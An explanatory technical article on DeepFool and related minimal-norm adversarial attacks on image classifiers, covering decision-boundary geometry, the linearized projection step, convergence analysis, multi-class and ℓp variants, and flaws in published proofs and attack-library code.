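# DeepFool and linearization-based minimal adversarial attacks

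## The distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary

DeepFool is an adversarial attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a neural network give it a different label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, introduced it in *DeepFool* (2015). Adversarial attacks search near an input for an adversarial example, which looks the same to a person but gets a different label from the classifier. DeepFool treats the classifier as if it were linear near the input, steps to where the linear version changes its label, and repeats from there. It produces an altered image, and the length of the change estimates how far the input lies from the nearest decision boundary. Researchers have used DeepFool and related attacks to compare networks and to study the shape of their boundaries.

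### Images as points

A 28-by-28 grayscale image, the format used in the standard MNIST set of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space. Images in CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, have 3,072 numbers each, and ImageNet photographs have far more. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and chooses the class with the highest logit as the label. This divides the space into regions with different labels. The decision boundary is the set of points where two regions meet and the top two logits are equal.

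Suppose a classifier labels two-pixel images "bright" or "dark", where each pixel value runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The logit for bright is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the logit for dark is always 2. The image x = (0.5, 0.3) has a bright logit of 2.7, so the classifier labels it bright. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2.

The gradient of a function with respect to the input lists how fast the function changes as each pixel changes, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. In the example, the lead of bright over dark has the gradient (3, 4) everywhere. Moving the image against the gradient shrinks the lead fastest, while moving it any distance along (4, −3), at right angles to the gradient, leaves the lead at 0.7. In a real network the gradient differs from point to point, but computing it at a given point takes only one backward pass.

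The distance to the boundary depends on the norm used to measure the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. Under this norm, the smallest change that reaches the line is (−0.084, −0.112), which has length 0.14 and meets the line at a right angle. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so once one pixel has moved by some amount, moving the other by the same amount doesn't increase the norm. The smallest change is then (−0.1, −0.1), which has size 0.1 and reaches the line at a different point, (0.4, 0.2).

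When an image has many pixels, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the same perturbation can differ greatly. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ limit, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, so distances in different norms are not comparable. Neither norm models human vision. Moosavi Dezfooli (2019) concedes in *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* that imperceptibility is very hard to define mathematically, and researchers use norms as a proxy for it.

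### The minimal-perturbation problem

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier at an input x as the length of the shortest perturbation r that changes the label:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

To get one number for a whole classifier, they divide each distance by the length of the image itself and average over the data:

ρ = mean of Δ(x) / ‖x‖₂

For the two-pixel image, this ratio is 0.14/0.583, or about 0.24. The ratio is much lower for real networks. The 2015 estimate for GoogLeNet, then a strong ImageNet classifier, was 0.0019, so on average a change about one five-hundredth as long as the image was enough to switch its label.

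Papers define this distance in slightly different ways, which matters when comparing their numbers. The definition above requires a change from the *predicted* label, so a misclassified image still has a positive distance. Other papers measure the distance to any label other than the *true* one, which is zero for a misclassified image. Many papers also require x + r to be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Dropping this requirement allows more perturbations, so it can only shorten the distance or leave it unchanged.

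One reason to measure this distance is that it is a property of the classifier alone. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that the average distance to the boundary does not depend on assumptions about an attacker's strength, and that making a classifier more robust in this sense means moving its boundary farther from the data.

The other reason is geometric. Where the boundary is smooth, the shortest ℓ2 path to it arrives at a right angle, so the minimal perturbation gives the boundary's orientation as well as its distance. A boundary in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space can't be drawn, so Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, probed it around 100 test images. They looked for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction at right angles to the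 first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction. The training method affected the distances much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

### Minimum size or fixed size

Many attacks do not look for the shortest perturbation. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks that use gradients, separates minimum-norm attacks from fixed-budget attacks by what each one optimizes. A minimum-norm attack such as DeepFool makes the perturbation as small as it can, under the constraint that the label must change. A fixed-budget attack takes a maximum size ε as given and, within that limit, makes the loss as large as it can. (The loss is the quantity that training drives down; it is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.)

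A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, while a fixed-budget attack returns success or failure at a given ε. Researchers usually summarize the fixed-budget results as robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly under attack at that ε. On the two-pixel image, where the boundary lies at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, a perfect fixed-budget attack fails at ε = 0.05 and succeeds at ε = 0.2, but neither result is enough to determine that distance.

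Robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images that are correctly labeled and whose distance exceeds ε, so one run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defenses by their robust accuracy and found that moving ε away from the customary ℓ2 value shifted 17 of them by at least five places. Robust accuracy at one ε therefore looks fragile as a general ranking of models, though a fixed budget still makes sense for someone who has a specific attacker in mind.

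### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The distance that an attack reports is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest decision boundary, provided that the perturbation changes the label. If an attack finds a label-changing perturbation of length 0.3, the boundary is at most 0.3 away, but it might be only 0.05 away in a direction that the attack never tried. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the exact distance. The regions of a deep network have no simple description, and a search that follows gradients can stop at a boundary point that is closer than its neighbors but not the closest overall. An estimate of ρ built from these distances can therefore be too high but not too low. Fixed-budget attacks also overestimate robustness, because every adversarial example they miss counts as a correct answer and raises the robust accuracy.

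A guaranteed lower bound on the distance requires verification, a mathematical proof that no perturbation below some size changes the label. Exact verification can determine the distance itself, but *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard. In practice, the known methods are too slow for large networks. Faster verifiers solve a relaxed version of the problem and can fail to certify a robust input, according to *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026).

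Verification can compute the minimal perturbation exactly for small networks, which gives a direct check on attacks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) did this for a small MNIST model and found that a strong attack of the time came within 12% of the minimum. This is encouraging, but a small digit classifier is about the easiest case, and the same margin isn't guaranteed on a large network.

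An upper bound can still be good enough to compare two models if it is about equally loose for both. If the attack works badly on one of them, that model will look more robust than it is.

### What existed before DeepFool

The problem itself was two years old in 2015. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had asked for the shortest r that gives x + r a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They called the exact computation hard and replaced it with a penalized problem:

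minimize c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, chosen label)

Here the loss is low when the network favors the chosen wrong label, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of r is penalized. If c is too large, r stays short and the label does not change, but if c is too small, the label changes with a longer r than necessary. The method searches over c, and each value it tries requires a new run of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), but the loss of a neural network is not convex.

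For one small MNIST network, adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise about five times that size caused an error rate of only 5%, so the network is evidently far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in a typical one.

The other predecessor gave up precision for speed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, linearized the loss around the input and took the best ℓ∞ step for that linear function. In this fast gradient sign method, every pixel moves by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

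r = ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The fast gradient sign method computes only one gradient per input. At ε = 0.25, it made a maxout network, a strong MNIST classifier at the time, mislabel 89.4% of the perturbed test digits. But the user has to choose ε, and the formula doesn't give the smallest value that would still cause an error.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared both methods with their own, DeepFool, on a CIFAR-10 network. The penalized optimization took more than 50 seconds per image on a laptop and gave ρ = 0.024. The fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds and gave 0.12, while DeepFool took 1.1 seconds and gave 0.023. The comparison somewhat overstates the fast gradient sign method's error, because they used a single ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, and most images would have needed less. Even so, before DeepFool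 researchers had to choose between a good estimate that was too slow for large datasets and a quick one that was far too high.

A bad estimate can also reverse a conclusion. In another experiment, the same team kept training that CIFAR-10 network on fast-gradient-sign examples and measured its robustness with both methods. DeepFool's estimates showed that robustness fell after the first extra pass through the data. The fast gradient sign method's estimates did not show this drop, and they overstated the training's overall effect.

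### Training against attacks, and testing the result

That experiment was a simple form of adversarial training, or training a model on inputs that an attack has perturbed. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used their fast gradient sign method this way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, in which an inner search finds the perturbation within a fixed size that raises the loss most, and the outer training adjusts the network to lower that worst-case loss. For the inner search they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region around the original image, moves the point back to the nearest permitted one. The fast gradient sign method is essentially PGD with a single step.

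Many other defenses relied on gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial perturbations, so the model looks robust even though small ones exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking.

Simply rescaling a network's logits can mask its gradients. Multiplying them all by a large constant leaves every predicted label the same, but brings the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the computed gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defense in nearly this condition. PGD had almost no success against it until they divided the logits by a constant.

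AutoAttack addresses weak testing with an ensemble of four attacks that runs at a fixed ε and needs no tuning by the user. It combines two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, one of which uses no gradients. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two of the more than 50 published models tested, and it became the standard test for new defenses.

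DeepFool computes its step directly from the logits, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change that step. But if a model's gradients are missing, wrong or random, the distances DeepFool reports may be far too large.

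## The linearized step for two classes

A two-class classifier can be written as a single function f(x), the logit of one class minus the logit of the other. The sign of f(x) gives the label, and f(x) = 0 on the decision boundary. DeepFool's step comes from the formula for the distance between a point and a plane.

### Projecting a point onto a hyperplane

Suppose first that the classifier is linear, so that f(x) = w·x + b. Here w·x multiplies the matching entries of w and x and adds up the products. The gradient of f is w everywhere, and the boundary is a hyperplane, the counterpart of a flat plane in any number of dimensions. A perturbation r reaches the hyperplane when f(x + r) = 0, which means

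w·r = −f(x)

Many perturbations satisfy this equation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is never more than ‖w‖ times ‖r‖ (all norms in this section are ℓ2), so each of them has a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖. Only a perturbation parallel to w is that short. Substituting r = t·w and solving for the number t gives

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

The point x + r is the projection of x onto the hyperplane. The step r points opposite to w when f is positive and along w when f is negative, so the same formula works on both sides of the hyperplane.

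For the two-pixel image, with f = 0.7 and w = (3, 4), the formula gives −(0.7/25) · (3, 4), which is the minimal ℓ2 perturbation found earlier.

### The binary algorithm

The f of a neural network is not linear, but near a point xᵢ it is close to its linearization:

f(xᵢ + r) ≈ f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r

Here ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient at xᵢ. Chan (2020), in *Min-Distance Attacks*, a lecture at Purdue University, rewrites the right-hand side as a linear classifier whose w is ∇f(xᵢ) and whose b collects all the constants. The projection formula then applies unchanged:

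rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

The two-class algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeats this step until the label changes:

1. Set x₀ = x and i = 0. The original image is the starting point.
2. While f(xᵢ) has the same sign as f(x₀), carry out lines 3 and 4. The loop ends as soon as the label differs from the original one.
3. Compute rᵢ from the formula above. This takes one forward pass for f and one backward pass for its gradient.
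4. Set xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ and add 1 to i.
5. Return the sum r₀ + r₁ + … of all the steps, which is the total displacement from the original image.

In the DeepFool paper's experiments, the loop usually needed fewer than three iterations. The points can approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation slightly, by the overshoot factor.

Line 3 uses only the current point xᵢ, so each step is the shortest path from xᵢ to the approximate boundary. The goal is to find the shortest path from x₀, which is a different problem after the first step, and the loop never checks whether a shorter total displacement would work.

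### One step on an ellipse

The function f = x² + 4y² − 4, where x and y are now the two coordinates of the input, shows what goes wrong when the boundary is curved. Its boundary is an ellipse that extends 2 units from the center along the x axis and 1 unit along the y axis, and f is negative inside it.

DeepFool starts at (1, 0.5), where f = −2. The gradient there is (2x, 8y) = (2, 4), and its squared length is 20. The step is therefore (2/20) · (2, 4) = (0.2, 0.4), and it lands at (1.2, 0.9), where f = 0.68. The sign of f has changed, so the loop stops. The perturbation has length 0.447, which is 28% longer than the true distance from (1, 0.5) to the ellipse, about 0.350.

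This excess has two causes. The first is that the step overshot the boundary. Under the linearization, f would be zero at the landing point, but f curves upward and reaches zero at 79% of the step, 0.353 from the start. A line search that shortens the perturbation without changing its direction would remove this part of the excess.

The other cause is the step's direction, which follows the gradient at the starting point. The step crosses the ellipse at (1.158, 0.815), where the direction perpendicular to the boundary differs from the step's by about 7 degrees. The nearest boundary point is near (1.111, 0.832), and shortening the step cannot make it land there because the direction stays the same.

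Stepping past the boundary accounts for 0.095 of the total excess of 0.098, and the direction accounts for only 0.003. These proportions depend on the function. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, measured the angle on CIFAR-10 networks and found that DeepFool's perturbations were far from perpendicular to the boundary on the larger networks, so their attack also corrects the direction.

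### Newton's method with many unknowns

With one unknown, the step moves x to x − f(x)/f′(x), which is Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. With n unknowns and one equation, the solutions normally form a surface, and so do the solutions of the linearized equation. A Newton-type method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the solutions of the linearized equation, and projection selects the one closest to the current point.

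Numerical analysts call this the normal flow algorithm. Walker and Watson (1990), in *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems*, discuss it as a tool for tracing implicitly defined curves. Each step is perpendicular, or normal, to the level set through the current point, which is the surface where the function keeps its current value. They proved that the iterates converge to a solution if the function is close enough to zero at the start. The theorem does not specify which solution in advance, because the solutions are not isolated points. They say researchers had taken a result of this kind for granted, but nobody had published it.

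DeepFool differs from the normal flow algorithm mainly in its stopping rule. *Simple Approximate Varieties for Sets of Empirical Points* (2010) gives a version of the normal flow algorithm that runs until the latest step is shorter than a small threshold. On the ellipse, this version would continue from (1.2, 0.9), where DeepFool stops. The value of f would fall from 0.68 to 0.030 and then to 0.00007, and the points would converge to a boundary point near (1.170, 0.811). That point is 0.354 from the start, still slightly farther than the nearest boundary point.

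All these later points lie outside the ellipse, because a function that curves upward everywhere stays above its tangent planes. If (1.2, 0.9) were the original image, DeepFool would approach the boundary very quickly but never cross it in exact arithmetic.

*Directional Newton methods in n variables* (Levin and Ben-Israel, 2001) showed that Newton steps for one equation in many unknowns converge quadratically even when they only approximately follow the gradient. Quadratic convergence means the error after each step is at most a constant times the square of the previous error.

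This step is also a gradient descent step on |f|, the distance of f from zero. In ordinary gradient descent the user chooses the step size, but DeepFool's formula sets it to |f(xᵢ)|/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², so it is large when f is far from zero and shrinks near the boundary. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, derive this formula and compare it with a well-known method for minimizing convex functions. Their problem differs from ordinary minimization because zero is not the lowest value of f, so the step may go up or down the gradient, depending on the sign of f.

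Their method also takes a shorter, damped step when |f| is large compared with the squared gradient norm, a safeguard that DeepFool lacks. The full Newton step is guaranteed to converge only when it starts near a solution, while the damped version can converge from any starting point if the gradient is never too small and never changes too fast.

### How quickly the steps shrink

In Proposition 1 of their paper, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give a convergence argument for DeepFool's own step. They assume that a ball of radius ε around x₀ contains a boundary point. They also assume that the gradient norm is at least a positive constant ζ everywhere in the ball, so f is nowhere flat there, and that the gradient is β-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most β times the distance between any two points.

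The second condition limits how far f can bend away from its linearization. After a move of length s, the two differ by at most βs²/2. DeepFool chooses its step so that the linearization is exactly zero at the new point, so whatever value f has there is entirely linearization error. If sᵢ is the length of step i, then

|f(xᵢ₊₁)| ≤ (β/2) sᵢ²

The next step has length |f(xᵢ₊₁)| / ‖∇f(xᵢ₊₁)‖, and the denominator is at least ζ. Therefore

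sᵢ₊₁ ≤ (β/2ζ) sᵢ²

The length of each step is at most β/(2ζ) times the square of the previous step's length. If the first step is shorter than 2ζ/β, the steps shrink faster and faster and their total length is finite, so the points converge. The first inequality then implies that f is zero at the limit.

On the ellipse, β is 8 and the smallest gradient norm at the points visited is 4.47, so β/(2ζ) is about 0.89. The steps of the normal flow algorithm from (1, 0.5) have lengths 0.447, 0.090, 0.0043 and 0.00001, all within the bound.

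The printed proposition requires ε < (ζ/β)², which can't be the right condition. The ratio ζ/β is a length, so the inequality compares a length with a squared length, and whether it holds depends on the units. Suppose ε = 0.3 and ζ/β = 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The condition fails, because 0.5² is 0.25. If we rescale the pixels to run from 0 to 255, without otherwise changing the network or the image, ε becomes 76.5 and ζ/β becomes 127.5, whose square is over 16,000, so the condition holds.

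The natural repair is ε < ζ/β. Two points in the ball are at most 2ε apart, so sᵢ is at most 2ε, and the bound on the next step becomes (βε/ζ) sᵢ. This shrinks if ε is less than ζ/β. But the argument also needs every iterate to stay inside the ball, and the published proof does not check this. (It also writes the update with the wrong sign and repeats an index, but neither slip affects the inequality above.)

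Polyak and Tremba's theorem for the full Newton step closes the gap. In the same notation, it defines δ = β|f(x₀)|/(2ζ²) and requires that δ be less than 1. It also requires that the ball's radius be at least

(2ζ/β) · (δ + δ² + δ⁴ + δ⁸ + …)

which is an upper bound on the total length of all the steps. Both requirements stay the same when the units change.

The theorem's conditions are also stricter than necessary. In the ellipse example, the steps converge quickly even though the conditions are not met. The ball would need a radius of at least 0.65, and a ball of that size around (1, 0.5) includes points where the gradient norm is below 1.2, which makes δ greater than 5. The theorem is even harder to use for a deep network, since ζ is usually unknown. Polyak and Tremba name the lower bound on the gradient as the difficult constant to estimate.

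### The boundary without its nearest point

Even a valid convergence proof guarantees only that f reaches zero. Where the boundary is smooth, a minimal perturbation must also be perpendicular to it, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that their proposition does not show whether DeepFool's perturbation is. That perturbation is a sum of gradients from different points. If the gradient changes direction between those points, the sum generally isn't perpendicular to the boundary at the final point.

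Even a perturbation that meets the boundary at a right angle may not be minimal. Suppose DeepFool starts inside the same ellipse at (1, 0), where f = −3 and the gradient is (2, 0). It moves along the x axis and lands at (2.5, 0). Shortening that perturbation to end on the boundary gives the point (2, 0), at a distance of 1 from the start, where the perturbation meets the ellipse at a right angle. But the boundary points (1.333, 0.745) and (1.333, −0.745) are only 0.816 from the start, and the gradient there doesn't point toward either of them.

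Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their algorithm greedy and say it may miss the optimal perturbation, though they believe the small perturbations it found are good approximations. Polyak and Tremba express the same reservation about their method, and they list an algorithm for finding the solution closest to the starting point as a subject for future research.

### When the gradient almost vanishes

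The step has length |f|/‖∇f‖, so a small gradient produces a long step unless f is small too. At (0.1, 0), near the center of the ellipse, f = −3.99 and the gradient is (0.2, 0). DeepFool moves 19.95 units, far outside the ellipse. Since the sign of f has changed, it stops and returns a perturbation about twenty times as long as the true distance, which is just under 1. The damped step of Polyak and Tremba would move only 0.025 units from the same point. This is slow, but it keeps the step closer to where the linearization is accurate.

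At the center, the gradient is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The linearized function is −4 everywhere and has no boundary to project onto, although the real boundary is 1 unit away. Pinta (2025), in *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations*, treats the general form of this case as pathological because the linearized equations may have no solution, which leaves the method with no next point.

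*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) links very small gradients to regions far from the decision boundary, where the network's output has nearly leveled off. Whether this affects DeepFool depends partly on the choice of f. Suppose the difference between two logits is linear and equals 10 at some image. With that difference as f, DeepFool reaches the boundary in one exact step. Now let f be the probability of the top class minus one half, which has the same boundary. The probability is 0.99995 and hardly changes near the image, so the step is about 1,100 times too long. Using logits avoids the flattening caused by converting them to probabilities, but the logits can still be flat.

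### ReLU networks

Many image classifiers use the ReLU, a unit that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) explains that the input space divides into regions, and that the network is exactly a linear function plus a constant inside each one.

If DeepFool's step stays within one linear region, the linearization is exact and a single step reaches the decision boundary at a right angle. No other boundary point in that region is closer to the starting point, but there might be a closer one in a neighboring region, where a different linear function applies. If the step leaves the region, f is no longer guaranteed to be zero where the step ends. The decision boundary may not pass through the starting region at all.

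Solving the problem in each region and keeping the shortest perturbation would give the exact minimum. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) explains that there are far too many regions for this to be practical, so its attack picks regions at random.

Proposition 1 also does not apply to ReLU networks. The gradient is constant within a region and jumps at the kink between two regions, so no finite β can bound its change there. Pinta proves fast convergence for some equations with kinks, but the theorem requires the linear prediction to be uniformly accurate near the solutions, and this fails if the boundary bends at a kink. He notes that the proof can be adapted to a weaker condition, roughly that the jumps in the gradient are small compared with the gradient itself. The distance to the boundary then shrinks by at least a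 fixed factor at each step.

Without such a condition, DeepFool can fail even on a function with three ReLUs. Take

f = |x| + 1 − max(0, y − 1)

where |x| is the sum of two ReLUs, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). From (2, 0), where f = 3 and the gradient is (1, 0), DeepFool steps to (−1, 0). There f = 2 and the gradient is (−1, 0), so the next step leads to (1, 0), and the one after that leads back to (−1, 0). The nearest boundary point is (0, 2), but the ReLU that depends on y is inactive at every point the algorithm visits, so the gradient never has a y component. The label never changes, and since the printed algorithm sets no limit on the number of steps, it would alternate between these two points forever.

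## Many classes, other norms and chosen targets

With more than two classes, a perturbation can push an image across any of several decision boundaries. DeepFool estimates the distance to each with the two-class formula and steps toward the nearest.

### The region of one class

Suppose the classifier is affine, so that each logit fₖ is a linear function of the input plus a constant, and let c be the label of the image x. The label stays c wherever f_c is at least as high as every other logit. Each comparison f_c ≥ fₖ holds on one side of a hyperplane, so the region where they all hold is a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat faces and no dents. With ten classes, it has at most nine faces.

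The distance from x to the hyperplane for class k is the gap between the two logits divided by the norm of the difference between their gradients:

dₖ = |fₖ(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇fₖ − ∇f_c‖₂

The smallest of these distances equals the distance from x to the boundary of the polyhedron. Some of the hyperplanes may not touch the polyhedron, but the nearest one always does, because if the straight path to it crossed another hyperplane first, that other hyperplane would be nearer.

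In a two-dimensional example, the input (u, v) starts at (0, 0). The logit of class c is always 5, the logit of class A is 3 + v, and the logit of class B is 2 + 3u. A's logit starts 2 below c's, and its gradient difference (0, 1) has norm 1, so its boundary is 2 units away. B's logit starts 3 below c's, but its gradient difference (3, 0) has norm 3, so its boundary is 1 unit away. DeepFool therefore moves toward B, to (1, 0), although A is the runner-up at the start.

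### The multi-class algorithm

In a neural network the region of a class is not a polyhedron. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate it by one at each iteration, using the logits and gradients at the current point:

1. Set x₀ = x and i = 0, and let c be the label of x₀.
2. While the label of xᵢ is still c, carry out lines 3 to 6.
3. For every other class k, compute the gap fₖ(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ) and the gradient difference wₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ).
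4. Let l be the class with the smallest |gap| / ‖wₖ‖₂.
5. Compute rᵢ = |f_l(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ)| · w_l / ‖w_l‖₂².
6. Set xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ and add 1 to i.
7. Return the sum of all the steps.

The reference class c stays fixed, but DeepFool chooses l again at every iteration (line 4), so the choice can change. For example, suppose the logit of B levels off, following 2 + 3u − 1.25u², while c and A stay as they were. The first step still goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0). There the logit of B is only 3.75 and its gradient has shrunk to (0.5, 0), which puts its estimated boundary 2.5 units away. The boundary of A is still 2 units away, so the next step goes to (1, 2), where the logits of A and c are equal.

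The logit of B never rises above 3.8, so B has no boundary with c. The first step moved toward a boundary that existed only in the linearization, and the later step did not undo that move. The total perturbation (1, 2) has length 2.24, while (0, 2), with length 2, would have been enough.

The formula for the approximate polyhedron in the DeepFool paper contains a slip. The linearized condition for class k should be

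fₖ(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ) + wₖ·(x − xᵢ) ≤ 0

but the printed version has x in place of x − xᵢ. For the two-pixel image, whose lead of 0.7 has the gradient (3, 4), the correct condition simplifies to 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 2, which is the true boundary. The printed one gives 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ −0.7, which holds for every valid image. The slip doesn't affect the algorithm, because lines 4 and 5 measure distances from xᵢ directly.

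### Other norms

Changing the norm changes both the distance to each hyperplane and the best direction in which to cross it. The derivation replaces the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with its generalization, Hölder's inequality:

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

A step that closes a gap of size g must satisfy w·r = g, so its ℓp norm is at least g/‖w‖_q. The two sides of the inequality are equal when each entry of r has the same sign as the matching entry of w and a size proportional to |wⱼ|^(q−1). Scaling such a vector so that w·r = g gives the step

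rⱼ = g · |wⱼ|^(q−1) · sign(wⱼ) / ‖w‖_q^q

For p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula gives the earlier projection. For p = ∞, q is 1 and every pixel moves by the same amount, g/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. For p = 1, the formula doesn't apply because q is infinite, but the inequality still implies that the whole change should go into the pixel with the largest gradient entry.

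With a gap of 5 and w = (3, −4), the ℓ2 step is (5/25) · (3, −4) = (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The ℓ∞ step is (5/7, −5/7), where the 7 is 3 + 4. Both steps close the gap exactly. The ℓ∞ step has a slightly greater Euclidean length, 1.01, but its largest change to any pixel is 0.71, compared with 0.8 for the ℓ2 step.

The nearest class can also depend on the norm. Suppose another class has the same gap of 5 and the gradient difference (5.2, 0). Its distance is 0.96 under both norms, so it is nearer than the previous class under ℓ2 (where that class is at 1) but farther under ℓ∞ (where that class is at 0.71). The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so changing more pixels by the same amount doesn't increase it. This favors classes whose gradient difference is spread over many pixels.

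The ℓ∞ step looks like the fast gradient sign method because both change every pixel by the same amount. DeepFool calculates that amount from the gap for each image, and takes the signs from the gradient of a logit difference instead of the gradient of the loss. In the 2015 experiments on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, ℓ∞ DeepFool found perturbations roughly two to three times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method. On the stronger CIFAR-10 network, the average perturbation size relative to the largest pixel value was 0.008 for DeepFool and 0.024 for the fast gradient sign method. Part of this difference arises because the comparison again used a single ε for each dataset.

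### The cost of many gradients

One forward pass computes all the logits, but each logit's gradient needs its own backward pass. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the algorithm as published would need 1,000 backward passes per iteration.

Most software therefore considers only the classes with the highest logits. The attack libraries CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox set the limit at ten by default. CleverHans includes the current class in the ten, which leaves nine alternatives, and re-ranks the classes at every iteration. *Improved DeepFool* (Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues, 2025) kept the limit of ten on a dataset with 200 classes, so each step ignored about 95% of them.

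The limit ranks classes by their logits alone, while DeepFool's criterion also uses the gradients. In the affine example, a limit of two would leave only c and A, and the reported distance would be 2 instead of 1. Leaving out classes can only increase the reported distance on an affine classifier. On a network it can occasionally help, such as when B levels off and is not worth approaching. Foolbox's documentation describes a small limit as usually sufficient and much faster, but gives no measurements. That seems plausible for most images, since a class ranked below tenth would need an unusually steep gradient difference to be the nearest.

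ARES, another attack library, computes a gradient for every class, and its documentation recommends DeepFool only for tasks with few classes. The source code printed there also has an error in the search for the nearest class. It resets the smallest distance to infinity before checking each class, so every class counts as the nearest so far, and the step goes toward the last class in the numbering. If the image belongs to that last class, the distance is still infinite when the search ends, and the resulting infinite step drives the pixel values to 0 or 1. Distances from this version would be a poor measure of a model's robustness.

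### Logits or probabilities

Implementations can also differ in which outputs they linearize. Softmax, the usual conversion from logits to probabilities, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. As in the two-class case, linearizing the probabilities can make steps too long. With many classes, it also distorts the comparison between classes.

In the affine example, logits of 5, 3 and 2 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Applying lines 3 and 4 to these probabilities gives estimated distances of 3.35 to A and 3.27 to B, but the true distances are 2 and 1. B is still estimated to be nearer, but only slightly, and the step is more than three times as long as it should be. A small change in the numbers would send DeepFool toward the wrong class.

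Log-probabilities do not have this problem. The log-probability of a class is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for all classes, which cancels when one class is subtracted from another. Foolbox accepts either logits or the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of a class. In exact arithmetic, both give the same step as long as the code uses differences between classes.

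### Keeping pixels in range

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues does not restrict pixel values to between 0 and 1. CleverHans and ARES clip them after each iteration, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If clipping removes part of the closed-form step, the step no longer reaches the linearized boundary.

Suppose the gap is 5, w is (3, −4), and the two pixels start at (0.5, 0.9). The ℓ2 step (0.6, −0.8) leads to (1.1, 0.1), which clipping changes to (1, 0.1). The first pixel has moved by 0.5 instead of 0.6, so a gap of 0.3 remains. The smallest valid perturbation in ℓ2 norm that closes the whole gap is (0.5, −0.875), which moves the second pixel 0.075 further.

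Repeating the clipped step approaches this solution on an affine two-class classifier. In the example, each further iteration closes 64% of the remaining gap, because only the second pixel can still move in the required direction. The attack therefore needs several steps, whereas it needs only one without pixel limits.

Both libraries clip the image but keep the running sum of the steps unclipped. After two steps in the example, the sum for the first pixel is 0.636, although the pixel has moved by only 0.5. If the gradient then changes, as it can in a network, and later steps darken the pixel, the first 0.136 of that movement does not change the clipped image.

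Clipping also happens after the class is chosen, so it cannot affect that choice. The distance formula may select a boundary that no valid image can reach in that direction, even when a slightly more distant one is easy to reach. The later Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack includes the pixel limits in the projection.

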